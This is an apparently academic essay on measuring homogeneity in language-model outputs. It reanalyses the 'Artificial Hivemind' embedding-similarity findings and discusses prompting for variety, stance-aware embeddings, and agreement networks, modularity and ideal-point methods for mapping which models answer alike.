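A similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the score for random pairs of answers, because the answers in a random pair respond to different requests. One might introduce an invented religion and the other explain what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same request will be much more similar than these, even if they express different ideas.

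Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They chose the pairs from the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, using two methods. For 50 requests, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 requests, they paired answers that Claude Fable 5 had labelled with different core ideas. The first method is partly circular because it uses embeddings both to separate the ideas and to measure their similarity, but the two methods gave close results, with a typical similarity of 0.72 for clusters and 0.70 for labels.

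| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | 61.2% |

After this correction, the original pairs still pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. This effect is substantial, but much smaller than in the comparison with random pairs.

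Some excess is inevitable, because a full pool also contains pairs that share an idea. A rough calculation gives a minimum for the share of such pairs, *s*. Suppose that 20% of pairs with different ideas pass 0.8 and that every pair with the same idea does. Then *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.612, so *s* is about 0.52. Using 32% instead of 20% gives 0.43. Some pairs with the same idea will fall below 0.8, which makes the true share higher, so about half of the pairs or more probably repeated an idea. This estimate is approximate because the 61.2% comes from a different sampling setting and set of requests. It also doesn't measure how often people would repeat each other.

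The stricter comparison may hide some homogenisation. Both answers in each pair come from models, and if models share a writing style, that style could raise the similarity score even when the ideas differ. Style on its own has almost no effect, since answers to different requests have a similarity of 0.111 when they come from the same model and 0.109 when they come from different models. Style might matter more when the answers also share a topic, but finding out would require answers written by people.

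No single similarity threshold can identify shared ideas on every request. For the 15 requests with labelled ideas, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, so a similarity of 0.8 would be strong evidence of a shared idea on some requests and almost no evidence on others. Even within a single request, a pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

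We also can't tell from average similarity alone whether a pool contains any minority ideas. Suppose pairs of metaphors of the same kind have an average similarity of 0.84, and other pairs 0.70. If 73% of pairs are of the same kind, the overall average is 0.80. A pool that contained only river metaphors, in slightly looser paraphrases, could also average 0.80.

The high average is not in doubt. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model in their own pool, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, these newer models were at least as repetitive as those in the original study, although the two studies used different prompts.

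### Which models wrote the most similar answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different models' answers were hard to tell apart. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. Those 50 answers came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten on some requests.

If every model wrote in its own distinctive way, all 50 answers would come from one model. If wording did not depend on the model at all, the 50 answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would then have a 12.5% chance of not appearing, so about 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models would appear on average. Eight models is closer to the first extreme than to the second.

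Neither extreme is a proper baseline, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because the 50 answers were the most similar ones, not a random sample. The count also leaves out the other 96% of the pool. Several models might produce the same stock phrase and otherwise write quite different things. Even identical answers are weak evidence of a hivemind if the prompt has an obvious response. For example, many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word.

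### Prompts that ask for originality

In the original version, Jiang and colleagues concluded that lasting solutions were "needed at the model training level". They based this on a failed attempt to increase variety with min-p, a sampling method that drops a candidate word if its probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. With min-p, 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7.

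Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is weak evidence about other ways to increase variety without retraining. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. An earlier reanalysis by some of the same researchers found no such benefit in the human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected.

In one test, 15 models received five reworded prompts on each of the twelve topics. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery and asked it to avoid clichés. The table compares this prompt with the plain one. Effective rank applies the order-1 formula to the directions in which the embeddings vary, so it is an effective number of directions, not of ideas.

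| Measure, averaged over twelve topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the pooled embeddings | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average distance between two pooled answers (1 minus cosine similarity) | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Most common idea's share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The effective rank nearly tripled, while the effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The prompt clearly made the most common idea less dominant, but whether it added new ideas is unclear. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least ten of the 100 labelled answers. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% under the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% under the two reworded prompts whose answers the researchers labelled. Some of these answers may contain rare new ideas, and others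 may just be hard to classify.

The new prompts also did little to make the models' answers differ more from one another. The average distance between the models' typical answers fell slightly under four of the five prompts and rose by 4% under the fifth. Most of the extra variety was within each model's answers, so a user could benefit from it without switching models. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the more varied metaphors were any good.

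Other attempts to increase variety have been less successful. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) found that neither raising the temperature nor telling a model what to avoid (negative prompting) made stories meaningfully more varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) studied models that exchanged text with one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds. Their outputs became more alike in meaning although the words still varied, and none of thirteen interventions reliably restored the variety. Models that keep exchanging text may converge for reasons that don't apply to separate answers, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot use.

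### What changed in the revised paper

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version in October 2026, a month after the critique. They use random pairs only as a reference for the scale and call them "not a matched baseline". They now describe the time metaphors as forming "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, without claiming that the answers contain only two groups. They also make a weaker claim about the need to change training.

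The main conclusion stands, however. The abstract still reports a pronounced hivemind effect and "strikingly similar outputs" from different models, and the text still describes the weaver as a secondary theme. The authors acknowledge that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation. The earlier version words the two-cluster claim more strongly than the current one, so anyone who cites the paper for that claim should check which version they are using.

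### Comparisons with human writing

Neither team compared the models with people who answered the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use it because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

Studies of other creative tasks do compare models with people, and they support the claim that models are less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets, and the models' ideas were more alike in all five. Those models are old, but *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) used newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to imitate human writers of metaphors. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, even the pool from people who had used AI to come up with ideas.

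Hatzel's evidence is especially useful because people, as well as three automatic methods, scored how similar the stories were to one another. Stories by ten models were consistently more alike than human-written stories from an online forum. A single model story could resemble a human story reasonably well, but the model stories as a group were less varied than the human ones.

These results make it harder to dismiss the hivemind as an artefact of the measure, at least in creative writing, but they don't show how much of the similarity is in the ideas. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) found that when models polish people's texts, the core content survives but the style becomes more uniform. Differences in the complexity of the writing shrank by 21% to 50%. If a model edited a hundred letters about compulsory voting, their wording could become more alike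 even if every letter kept all its arguments.

Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that models' answers share meaning but differ in form. A single embedding score hides this distinction, so an average similarity of 0.8 could come from different arguments written in the same style or from the same argument written in different styles.

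### From metaphors to contested questions

Contested questions make up very little of the evidence for a hivemind. In the *Artificial Hivemind* dataset, 2.5% of the requests fall into a category for controversial questions and 2.3% into one for questions about values. Some of these call for only one side, such as a request for strong arguments for why some people allow the death penalty. A model that follows this instruction will argue for one side no matter how much its answers to a neutral question would vary. Neither research team measured stance.

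Embeddings also handle opposing arguments less well than metaphors, because the two sides of a debate often share most of their vocabulary. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments that support or attack a given claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments the best standard model retrieved were about the right claim but on the wrong side. If the two sides were equally common, a model that ignored stance would get about half wrong.

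Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pairs of answers with the same viewpoint have a similarity above 0.8, and that 60% of pairs with opposing viewpoints do too. If every answer in a pool supports compulsory voting for the same reason, 90% of pairs exceed the threshold. If the pool is split evenly between one argument for and one against, half of all pairs share a viewpoint, so 75% exceed it. That is more than the 61.2% in *Artificial Hivemind*, even though the pool is evenly split.

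Extra training can make embeddings much more sensitive to stance. When Sparacino and colleagues trained the same model on opposing arguments, its wrong-side errors fell from 39.7% to 2%. In another test, the rate at which it retrieved arguments with the right stance on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. This matters less in a study of viewpoints, because all the answers in a pool address the same proposition. The researchers tested only searches, so the method would need a separate check on pairs of answers before being used to measure diversity.

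To apply the stricter comparison to contested questions, a researcher would first label a sample of answers by stance and main reason, then measure similarity separately for pairs with the same viewpoint, pairs on the same side with different reasons, and pairs on opposite sides. If the three sets of scores overlap heavily, the researcher can't use similarity to count the viewpoints in the full pool. The researcher would have to repeat this test for each proposition, because the typical similarity between different ideas varied so much from one request to another.

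An effective number of 1.86 for answers about compulsory voting, reported without each argument's share of the answers, might suggest a debate between two roughly equal camps. It could just as well come from a pool like the single-metaphor answers, in which 85% make the same argument and the rest are spread across ten others. A user could ask several times and never see the opposing case in the second pool, though it would soon appear in the first. But the second pool does contain rare arguments, so a prompt that asks for other views might bring them out.

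Answers that list arguments also need separate treatment. A model asked about compulsory voting may set out four arguments and endorse none, much as the Gemini models offered several metaphors. If the researcher counts every argument, a few models that write long lists can make the whole pool look diverse. Recording only one main reason per answer discards most of what the lists contain. Researchers can avoid both distortions by reporting results for answers that commit to a position and counting the arguments in lists separately.

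## Mapping which models answer alike

The between-model number from the section on counting shows how much models differ, but not which ones. The same middling value for ten models could come from two opposed camps or from ten models that each differ a little from the rest. An agreement network distinguishes these cases. Each node is a model, and each link shows how often two models answer alike. Researchers have long drawn such networks of survey respondents and legislators, and most of the evidence about the method comes from those studies.

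### From a table of answers to a network

The researcher starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each proposition. Each cell contains a score for the model's stance, such as 1 for "for", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "against". Here is an invented example.

| | Compulsory voting | Wealth tax | Nuclear power | Voting at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
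| Model C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to calculate how similar each pair of rows is. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, put the answers to every survey question on a scale from −1 to 1 and use this formula:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *n* − Σ |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ|

Here *n* is the number of questions, *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ are two respondents' answers to one question, and the sum covers all the questions. Two respondents with identical answers score *n*, and two at opposite extremes on every question score −*n*. Models A and B differ by 1 on a single proposition, so their similarity is 3. The similarity is 0 for B and C and −1 for A and C. If the researcher keeps only links with a similarity of at least 3, A and B are connected and C has no links.

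Dinkelberg and colleagues applied this method to the 2016 American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes. They chose eight questions, on subjects such as abortion, guns and welfare, which 3,081 people had answered in full. They lowered the threshold for a link until at least 80% of these people belonged to one connected network. At the final threshold of 7.0, two linked people could differ by a total of only about 1 across all eight questions. The network had 50,143 links between 2,714 people. The analysis excluded the other 367, who had no path to this network.

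The researchers used the Girvan–Newman algorithm, which finds groups in a network by removing the links that bridge them. At each step, it traces the shortest routes between all pairs of people and removes the link that carries the most routes, until the network splits. The first split separated only 41 people from the other 2,673. The researchers ran the algorithm again on the larger part, which split into groups of 1,818 and 855 after the algorithm had removed 190 links. The larger group was mostly Democrats and the smaller mostly Republicans, although the algorithm did not use data on party.

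This result shows that the method can recover a real political division from answers alone, at least when the division is well known and there are thousands of respondents. In simulated surveys of 100 people, the algorithm and two alternatives also sorted respondents reliably when the groups' typical answers were far apart. They made more mistakes when the groups' answers overlapped, and fewer when the survey had more questions.

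A model may answer the same question fifty times, while a survey respondent answers it once. Averaging the fifty answers can make a divided model look neutral. A better way to compare two models is to draw one answer at random from each and calculate the chance that the two answers take the same stance or express the same viewpoint. That chance is 0% for the split pair from the first section and 50% for the mixed pair.

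The same calculation on two answers from one model measures how much the model agrees with itself, which is a useful baseline for its agreement with other models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made a similar comparison for 23 models in 13 languages, using the similarity of embeddings instead of stance. Average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models produced more variety than asking the same model again.

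### Which questions create the groups

Dinkelberg and colleagues also tested how much each question contributed to the groups. They first measured the scatter within the groups by squaring the distance between each person's answer and their group's average, then adding up the squares for all questions. Next, they randomly shuffled the answers to one question among all respondents, leaving the groups and the other answers unchanged. If the question separates the groups, shuffling mixes the two sides' answers and increases the scatter.

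Suppose six models form two groups of three. All three models in one group support compulsory voting and all three in the other oppose it, so this proposition contributes no scatter. Shuffling its answers among the six models usually gives each group two answers of one kind and one of the other, and the scatter is 4.8 on average. If all six models support another proposition, shuffling its answers changes nothing.

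In the election study, the researchers shuffled each question about 125 times. Welfare had the largest effect, with a score of 0.140 for the relative change in scatter, followed by race relations at 0.072. Immigration had the smallest, at 0.016. A question will also score low if it divides people within each group as much as it divides the groups from each other, so a low score does not mean that people agree.

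The length of the answer scale may have affected the ranking. Welfare had three options, so neighbouring answers were 1 apart, compared with a third on a seven-point scale. A one-step disagreement about welfare therefore counted for more in the network. Scale length can't fully explain the ranking, since guns and gay marriage also had three options and scored only 0.039 and 0.028. A study of models can avoid the problem by using the same scale for every proposition.

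Shuffling describes the groups but can't confirm that they are real, because they come from the same answers. Even if a dozen models were divided by chance, some propositions would seem to explain the division.

### Scoring a division into groups

The Girvan–Newman algorithm will split any network if it removes enough links, so the researcher needs a way to judge whether a split is worth making. The usual score is modularity, which measures how much more linked the groups are internally than chance predicts. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as a sum over the groups:

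*Q* = Σ [*e*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *e* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the sum of its members' link counts. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if links joined nodes at random but every node kept the same number of links.

Suppose six models are linked in two triangles, and one extra link joins the triangles. The network has seven links, three in each triangle and one between them. The models in each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 links, so *d* is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

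*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) = 0.357

If the researcher puts all six models in one group, the score is 7/7 − (14/14)², or 0. If every model is its own group, the score is −0.173. Splitting the models into the two triangles gives the highest score, so a program that maximises modularity would report those two groups.

Waugh, Pei and colleagues (2011), in *Party Polarization in Congress*, used modularity to study votes in the US House and Senate. They did not set a threshold. Instead, they linked every pair of legislators and gave each link a weight, *A*ᵢⱼ, equal to the share of votes on which the two agreed. The formula then becomes

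*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ [*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*]

where *k*ᵢ is the total weight of legislator *i*'s links, *m* is the total weight in the network, and the sum covers ordered pairs in the same group. The researchers built a network for each chamber in each of the first 109 Congresses, 218 in all. They ran several algorithms on every network and kept the division with the highest modularity. These maximum scores ranged from 0.039 to 0.364 in the House and from 0.061 to 0.285 in the Senate.

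The method does not assume that parties are the relevant groups, which is useful when alliances cross party lines. Waugh and colleagues found three or more groups in 35 of the 109 Houses and 67 of the 109 Senates, although some of the extra groups were tiny. In the Congress elected in 1814, the House voted in three groups of 80, 71 and 44 members, though it nominally had two parties. The dominant party formally broke up about a decade later.

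A researcher can also calculate the modularity of a known division and compare it with the maximum. *Community Structure in Congressional Cosponsorship Networks* (Zhang, Friend and colleagues, 2007) did this with networks that linked members of Congress who had sponsored the same bills. In the House, the division by party scored 65% of the maximum in 1979–80 and 95% in 2003–04, so party had come to explain the groups almost as well as any division could. A researcher could calculate the same ratio for language models divided by developer.

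### Agreement that modularity cannot see

Modularity depends on how agreement is distributed among the models, not on how much of it there is. Multiplying every link weight *A*ᵢⱼ by the same constant also multiplies *k*ᵢ, *m* and the expected weight, *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*, by that constant. The difference in the square brackets therefore changes by the same factor, but dividing by 2*m* cancels it, so modularity stays the same.

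The table shows four invented networks of six models. In the last two, the models form two groups of three.

| Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups | Mean agreement | Maximum modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 96% | 48% | 67% | 0.071 |
| 72% | 36% | 50% | 0.071 |

Any two models in the first network give the same answer to nearly every proposition, while any two in the second agree about half the time, as expected by chance. The best division of either network is a single group of all six models, which always has a modularity of 0. A reader who saw only the modularity could not tell whether the models were homogenised or agreed no more often than chance. Studies should therefore always report mean agreement alongside modularity, and preferably the full table of agreement between pairs.

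The weighted formula can also miss real groups when there are few models. In a network of two groups of three, each model has two partners in its own group and three outside it, so splitting the network scores above 0 only if agreement within the groups is more than 1.5 times agreement between them. If models agree 96% of the time within groups and 70% between them, the best score is still 0. With two groups of 50, the ratio would only need to exceed about 1.02. A method that works well for Congress may therefore find no groups among a handful of chatbots, even if they clearly form two camps.

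Low modularity is hard to interpret in one real case, the Italian Parliament. Amelio and Pizzuti (2015), in *Mining and Analyzing the Italian Parliament*, divided votes from 2008 to 2011 into seven periods and linked any two of the 612 members who had voted alike at least 60% of the time. Modularity dropped sharply in the last period, just before the government fell. Amelio and Pizzuti concluded that party organisation had disappeared and that members voted independently of their groups. But with a 50% threshold, nearly 90% of all possible links were present in that period. If members had voted by tossing fair coins, only about half the pairs would have reached that threshold. The low modularity may therefore be partly due to votes on which the parties agreed.

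A network can also split cleanly even though its members mostly agree. Dinkelberg and colleagues studied a 2018 survey with 13 questions about science and health, and describe Singapore as one of five countries with polarised groups. Removing only 12 of the country's 5,015 links separated 327 people from 129. The threshold for a link was 11.5 out of 13, so even two people who fell just short of it gave very similar answers. The split shows that few people bridged the groups, but not that the groups were far apart. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the level of polarisation.

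### When everyone agrees on a proposition

Studies of voting usually leave out unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. Waugh and colleagues dropped every vote in which the minority was smaller than 3%. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) began with 5,620 UN General Assembly resolutions and removed the 65 on which every voting country made the same choice. This makes sense for finding blocs, because a unanimous vote doesn't show who sides with whom.

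Unanimous votes matter most for a study of homogenisation. Suppose six models answer 100 contested propositions. They all agree on 80, and on the other 20 they divide into the same two groups of three.

| | All 100 propositions | Only the 20 that divide the models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within groups | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement between groups | 80% | 0% |
| Mean agreement | 88% | 40% |
| Maximum modularity | 0 | 0.5 |

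Both columns describe the same models, but the first suggests a near-consensus and the second suggests two camps that disagree about everything. If informed people disagree about all 100 propositions, the models' unanimity on 80 of them is the study's most important finding, and the second column does not show it.

Keeping all the propositions also causes a problem, because modularity no longer reveals the two camps. The best solution is to report results for both the full set and the divisive propositions, along with the share of propositions on which every model took the same stance. The full set measures how much the models agree overall, and the divisive propositions show which models disagree with each other.

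The rule for dropping propositions also depends on how many models the study includes. In the modern House, a 3% minority is at least 13 members. Among six models, one dissenting model is 17%, so the rule would remove only unanimous propositions. Adding one model that often disagrees with the others could bring dozens of them back. A fixed list of propositions avoids this problem.

Before treating unanimity as a finding, the researcher should use the negated propositions to rule out a shared habit of agreeing.

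### Where to draw the line

A threshold makes a network easier to read, but it can turn a small difference in agreement into complete separation. Suppose there are two groups of three models, and any two models agree on 96% of propositions if they are in the same group and 90% if they are not. With a threshold of 95%, the network consists of two unconnected triangles, and its modularity is 0.5. With a threshold of 85%, every model is linked to every other, and the highest possible modularity is 0. The first network alone doesn't show how much the two groups agree.

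Small changes in the threshold can also matter with real data. MacCarron, Maher and Quayle (2020), in *Identifying opinion-based groups from survey data*, introduced the scoring method that Dinkelberg and colleagues used. In the French part of the 2018 science survey, a threshold of 12 out of 13 put 31% of respondents in the largest connected network, while a threshold of 11.5 put more than 65% there. MacCarron and colleagues warn against comparing networks with different thresholds. They also note that lowering the threshold only until most people are connected will miss small groups with extreme opinions.

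These warnings apply to the rule of lowering the threshold until 80% of respondents are connected. If models agree more this year than last year, the rule will probably choose a higher threshold, and the two networks may look much the same. To study change over time, the researcher should keep the threshold fixed across years and show the results for several thresholds. The researcher should also mention the models left out of the main network, since the most unusual model may add the most viewpoints.

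Another approach is to judge each link against the other links of the same node. In *Network analysis approach to Likert-style surveys*, Dalka, Sachmpazidi and colleagues (2022) built a network of survey questions and kept a link only if it was unusually strong for at least one of the two questions it joined. At the 5% level they describe as typical for smaller networks, a network of twenty models would keep roughly one link per model, which is enough to show each model's closest match but too few to find groups. For a few dozen models, it is simpler to keep all the weights and print the whole table.

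### Groups that come and go

In a small network, one pair of models can change the result. The two triangles score 0.5 with no link between them, 0.357 with one, 0.25 with two and 0.167 with three. Whether a link exists may depend on a single answer. In a study of 40 propositions, one different answer changes a pair's agreement by 2.5 percentage points, and an observed agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

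The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. Dinkelberg and colleagues compared the Girvan–Newman groups with those from hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The two methods put 98.5% of people in matching groups in Singapore, but only 54% in Cameroon. Two unrelated divisions with the same group sizes would match for about 59% of people, so the agreement in Cameroon was no better than chance.

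Good and colleagues explain why algorithms that all maximise modularity can still disagree. In a network with 20 well-separated groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 0.005, and there are at least 524,288 ways to combine groups with such a small loss. Algorithms can therefore return very different divisions with nearly identical scores. A dozen models can be grouped in far fewer ways, but the best division may still score only slightly higher than the next best.

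They also show that the division with the higher score is not always the more sensible one. In a ring of 24 tight groups, each joined to its neighbours by single links, keeping the groups separate scores 0.8674, while merging them in pairs scores 0.8712. Researchers can look for smaller groups by multiplying the expected weight in the formula by a number greater than 1. When Amelio and Pizzuti raised this number from 1 to 1.9, the main centre-left party stayed almost entirely in one group, but the main centre-right party split from one group into 14. A group that appears across several settings is more convincing than one that appears at only one.

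Maximum scores from different networks are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the network and the number of groups. A network of two equal groups with no links between them scores 0.5, and a network of four such groups scores 0.75. Random networks also score above 0, because some nodes happen to have more links with each other than expected, so a positive score is not enough to show that models form real groups.

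A researcher can check the groups by resampling the propositions. From a list of 40, the researcher draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then rebuilds the network and finds the groups again. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and tabulates how often each pair of models falls in the same group. A pair that stays together 950 times probably belongs together, while a pair that does so 550 times should not be described as a bloc. Related propositions, such as a statement and its negation or several statements about immigration, should be drawn as a set. Otherwise, the check will count one disagreement as several independent ones.

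Researchers often compare whole divisions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for groups that match only by chance. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used it to compare the groups in networks built from people's answers with those in networks built from models' answers. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups scored 0.461 against the human ones. The index can also measure how closely each resampled division matches the original.

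Resampling shows whether the groups depend on a few propositions, but it can't correct a biased list. If 30 of the 40 propositions are about economics, the groups will mostly reflect answers about economics in nearly every repetition.

### Maps of language models so far

A search of preprints found no study that builds a network of language models based on their agreement about contested propositions and then looks for groups in it. The search did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist. Several studies have done part of this mapping.

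The closest work is *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025), which gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about subjects such as family, work and education. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, each representing a different cultural region, and the models did not see which region an answer represented. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, in 20.2% of cases on average. Rahman and Salam then compared the models' overall shares for the regions using a measure of divergence that is 0 when the shares are identical, and repeatedly merged the most similar models into groups.

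They conclude that the models group more by developer than by country. Two Llama models diverged by only 0.0033, and two Gemini models by 0.0103. Both broad groups included Chinese and American models. The pattern has exceptions, though. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 diverged by only 0.0032, while two successive Claude models diverged by 0.0398.

The larger limitation is that overall shares don't show whether two models made the same choices. Two models could each pick the Nordic answer 20% of the time but on entirely different dilemmas. If both had the average shares and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only about 12% of the dilemmas, but their divergence would be 0, the same as if they agreed on every dilemma.

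*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. The study had models vote on bills and placed each model on a map by the average share of Democrats and the average share of Republicans in Congress who had voted the same way. Two models at the same point on the map may have disagreed about many bills. The results are also a reason to count models in the same family separately, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 leaned Democratic and the 70-billion-parameter version leaned Republican.

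*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) grouped models by the correlation between their moral judgments across countries and topics. Versions of GPT-2 were close together, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o joined other models only at the last stages of the grouping. Correlation compares models proposition by proposition, but it ignores a constant difference between them. If one model scores three propositions 2, 1 and 0 and another scores them 0, −1 and −2, the correlation is perfect although the models never take the same position. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore calculated both the correlation and the average absolute difference between each pair of their six models across the 107 Swedish propositions.

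Raw agreement can be misleading too, as Chupilkin's study shows. He asked four models to support, oppose or abstain on 5,555 UN resolutions, and compared their votes with those of countries, not with each other's. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%. These rates alone mean that GPT-5 and Gemini agreed on at least 85.8% of the resolutions, whatever their content, and that GPT-5 and DeepSeek agreed on at most 40.5%. A network of the four models based on raw agreement would therefore mainly show how often each one supports resolutions. Chupilkin also estimated ideal points, which are positions on a scale that gives more weight to votes that separate countries. For three of the models, this changed the closest permanent member of the Security Council from China to Russia.

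A shared rare answer is stronger evidence of a connection between two models than a shared common one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for single words, and 95% of the answers for trees were "oak". Two models that both answer "oak" therefore have little more in common than any other two. But models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. A map of contested questions could likewise show which pairs of models share uncommon viewpoints, as well as how often they agree overall.

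## Why models are not like voters

Modularity sorts models into groups but doesn't place them on a scale. To do that, researchers usually estimate ideal points, as Chupilkin did with votes on UN resolutions. Political scientists developed this method for legislatures, and much of what makes it work there is missing in a group of a dozen chatbots.

### From votes to positions

The method is based on the spatial voting model, which places policies on a line, such as one from left to right. The policy a legislator most prefers is called their ideal point. Each vote is a choice between two points on the line, the policy if the bill passes and the policy if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the one closer to their ideal point, with some randomness.

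Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, turn this idea into a formula. Let θ be the legislator's position, *a* the policy if the bill passes and *b* the policy if it fails. The value of each outcome is minus its squared distance from θ, plus a random term. Leaving out the random terms, passing beats failing by

−(θ − *a*)² + (θ − *b*)² = *b*² − *a*² + 2(*a* − *b*)θ

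The θ² terms cancel, so the result changes in a straight line with θ. If the random terms follow a suitable distribution with spread σ, the probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βθ))

Here α = (*b*² − *a*²)/σ is the item intercept, which sets how likely a legislator at position 0 is to vote yes. The item slope, β = 2(*a* − *b*)/σ, sets how sharply support changes with position, and in which direction. Exam designers use the same formula, the two-parameter item response model, with a pupil's ability in place of θ.

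Suppose three legislators sit at −1 (left), 0 and +1 (right). The first bill below would move policy from +1 to −1, with σ = 2. The second would move policy from +5, which is far from all three legislators, to 0, with σ = 5.

| Position | First bill (α = 0, β = −2) | Second bill (α = 5, β = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% yes | 99.9% yes |
| 0 | 50% yes | 99.3% yes |
| +1 | 12% yes | 95.3% yes |

The legislator at −1 is 7.4 times as likely as the one at +1 to vote yes on the first bill, but only 1.05 times as likely to vote yes on the second. A yes vote on the second bill is therefore almost no evidence of a legislator's position.

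The researcher knows only the votes, so a program searches for the positions, slopes and intercepts that make those votes most probable. The votes don't determine which end of the scale is liberal and which is conservative, so the researcher has to choose. For Supreme Court cases, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* anchored the conservative end with Justice Scalia and the liberal end with Justice Ginsburg.

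A legislature suits this method because it has many voters, real divisions between them, fairly stable positions, and a fixed membership. Clinton and Jackman (2009) point out that legislators are not a random sample from a larger population either, but a legislature's rules determine who belongs to it and give each member one vote, and no such rules exist for language models.

### Which models get a vote

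Suppose four developers each have one model, and each model always gives one viewpoint on compulsory voting that the other three never give. Developer A then releases five more versions of its model, all of which answer like the first. The table shows three ways to weight the nine models, with invented usage figures.

| Viewpoint | Four original models | Nine models, equal weight | Equal weight per developer | Weighted by usage |
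|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: equal representation (A) | 25% | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| For: civic duty (B) | 25% | 11% | 25% | 70% |
| Against: personal liberty (C) | 25% | 11% | 25% | 15% |
| Neutral: effects differ by place (D) | 25% | 11% | 25% | 5% |
| Effective number (order 1) | 4.00 | 2.73 | 4.00 | 2.49 |

With equal weight per model, the new releases change every share and cut the effective number by almost a third, although the set of viewpoints is the same as before. They can also change the scale. Among the four original models, all six pairs disagree, and three of them include A's model. Among all nine models, 18 of the 21 disagreeing pairs include one of A's. A program that estimates the main line of disagreement will therefore probably place it between developer A and everyone else.

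The right weighting depends on what the study measures. Weighting models by usage suits a study of the answers people receive, provided the usage figures cover political questions and the versions people use. Weighting developers equally is better for a study of what different companies offer. It prevents one company from dominating the result by releasing many versions, but averaging a company's models can hide large differences between them.

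In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires and found large differences between models from the same developer. On the main dimension of the answers, where models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The questionnaires weren't about politics, but the results are a reason not to assume that a developer has one typical model. A better rule is to give each developer the same total weight and divide it among its models, keeping their answers separate.

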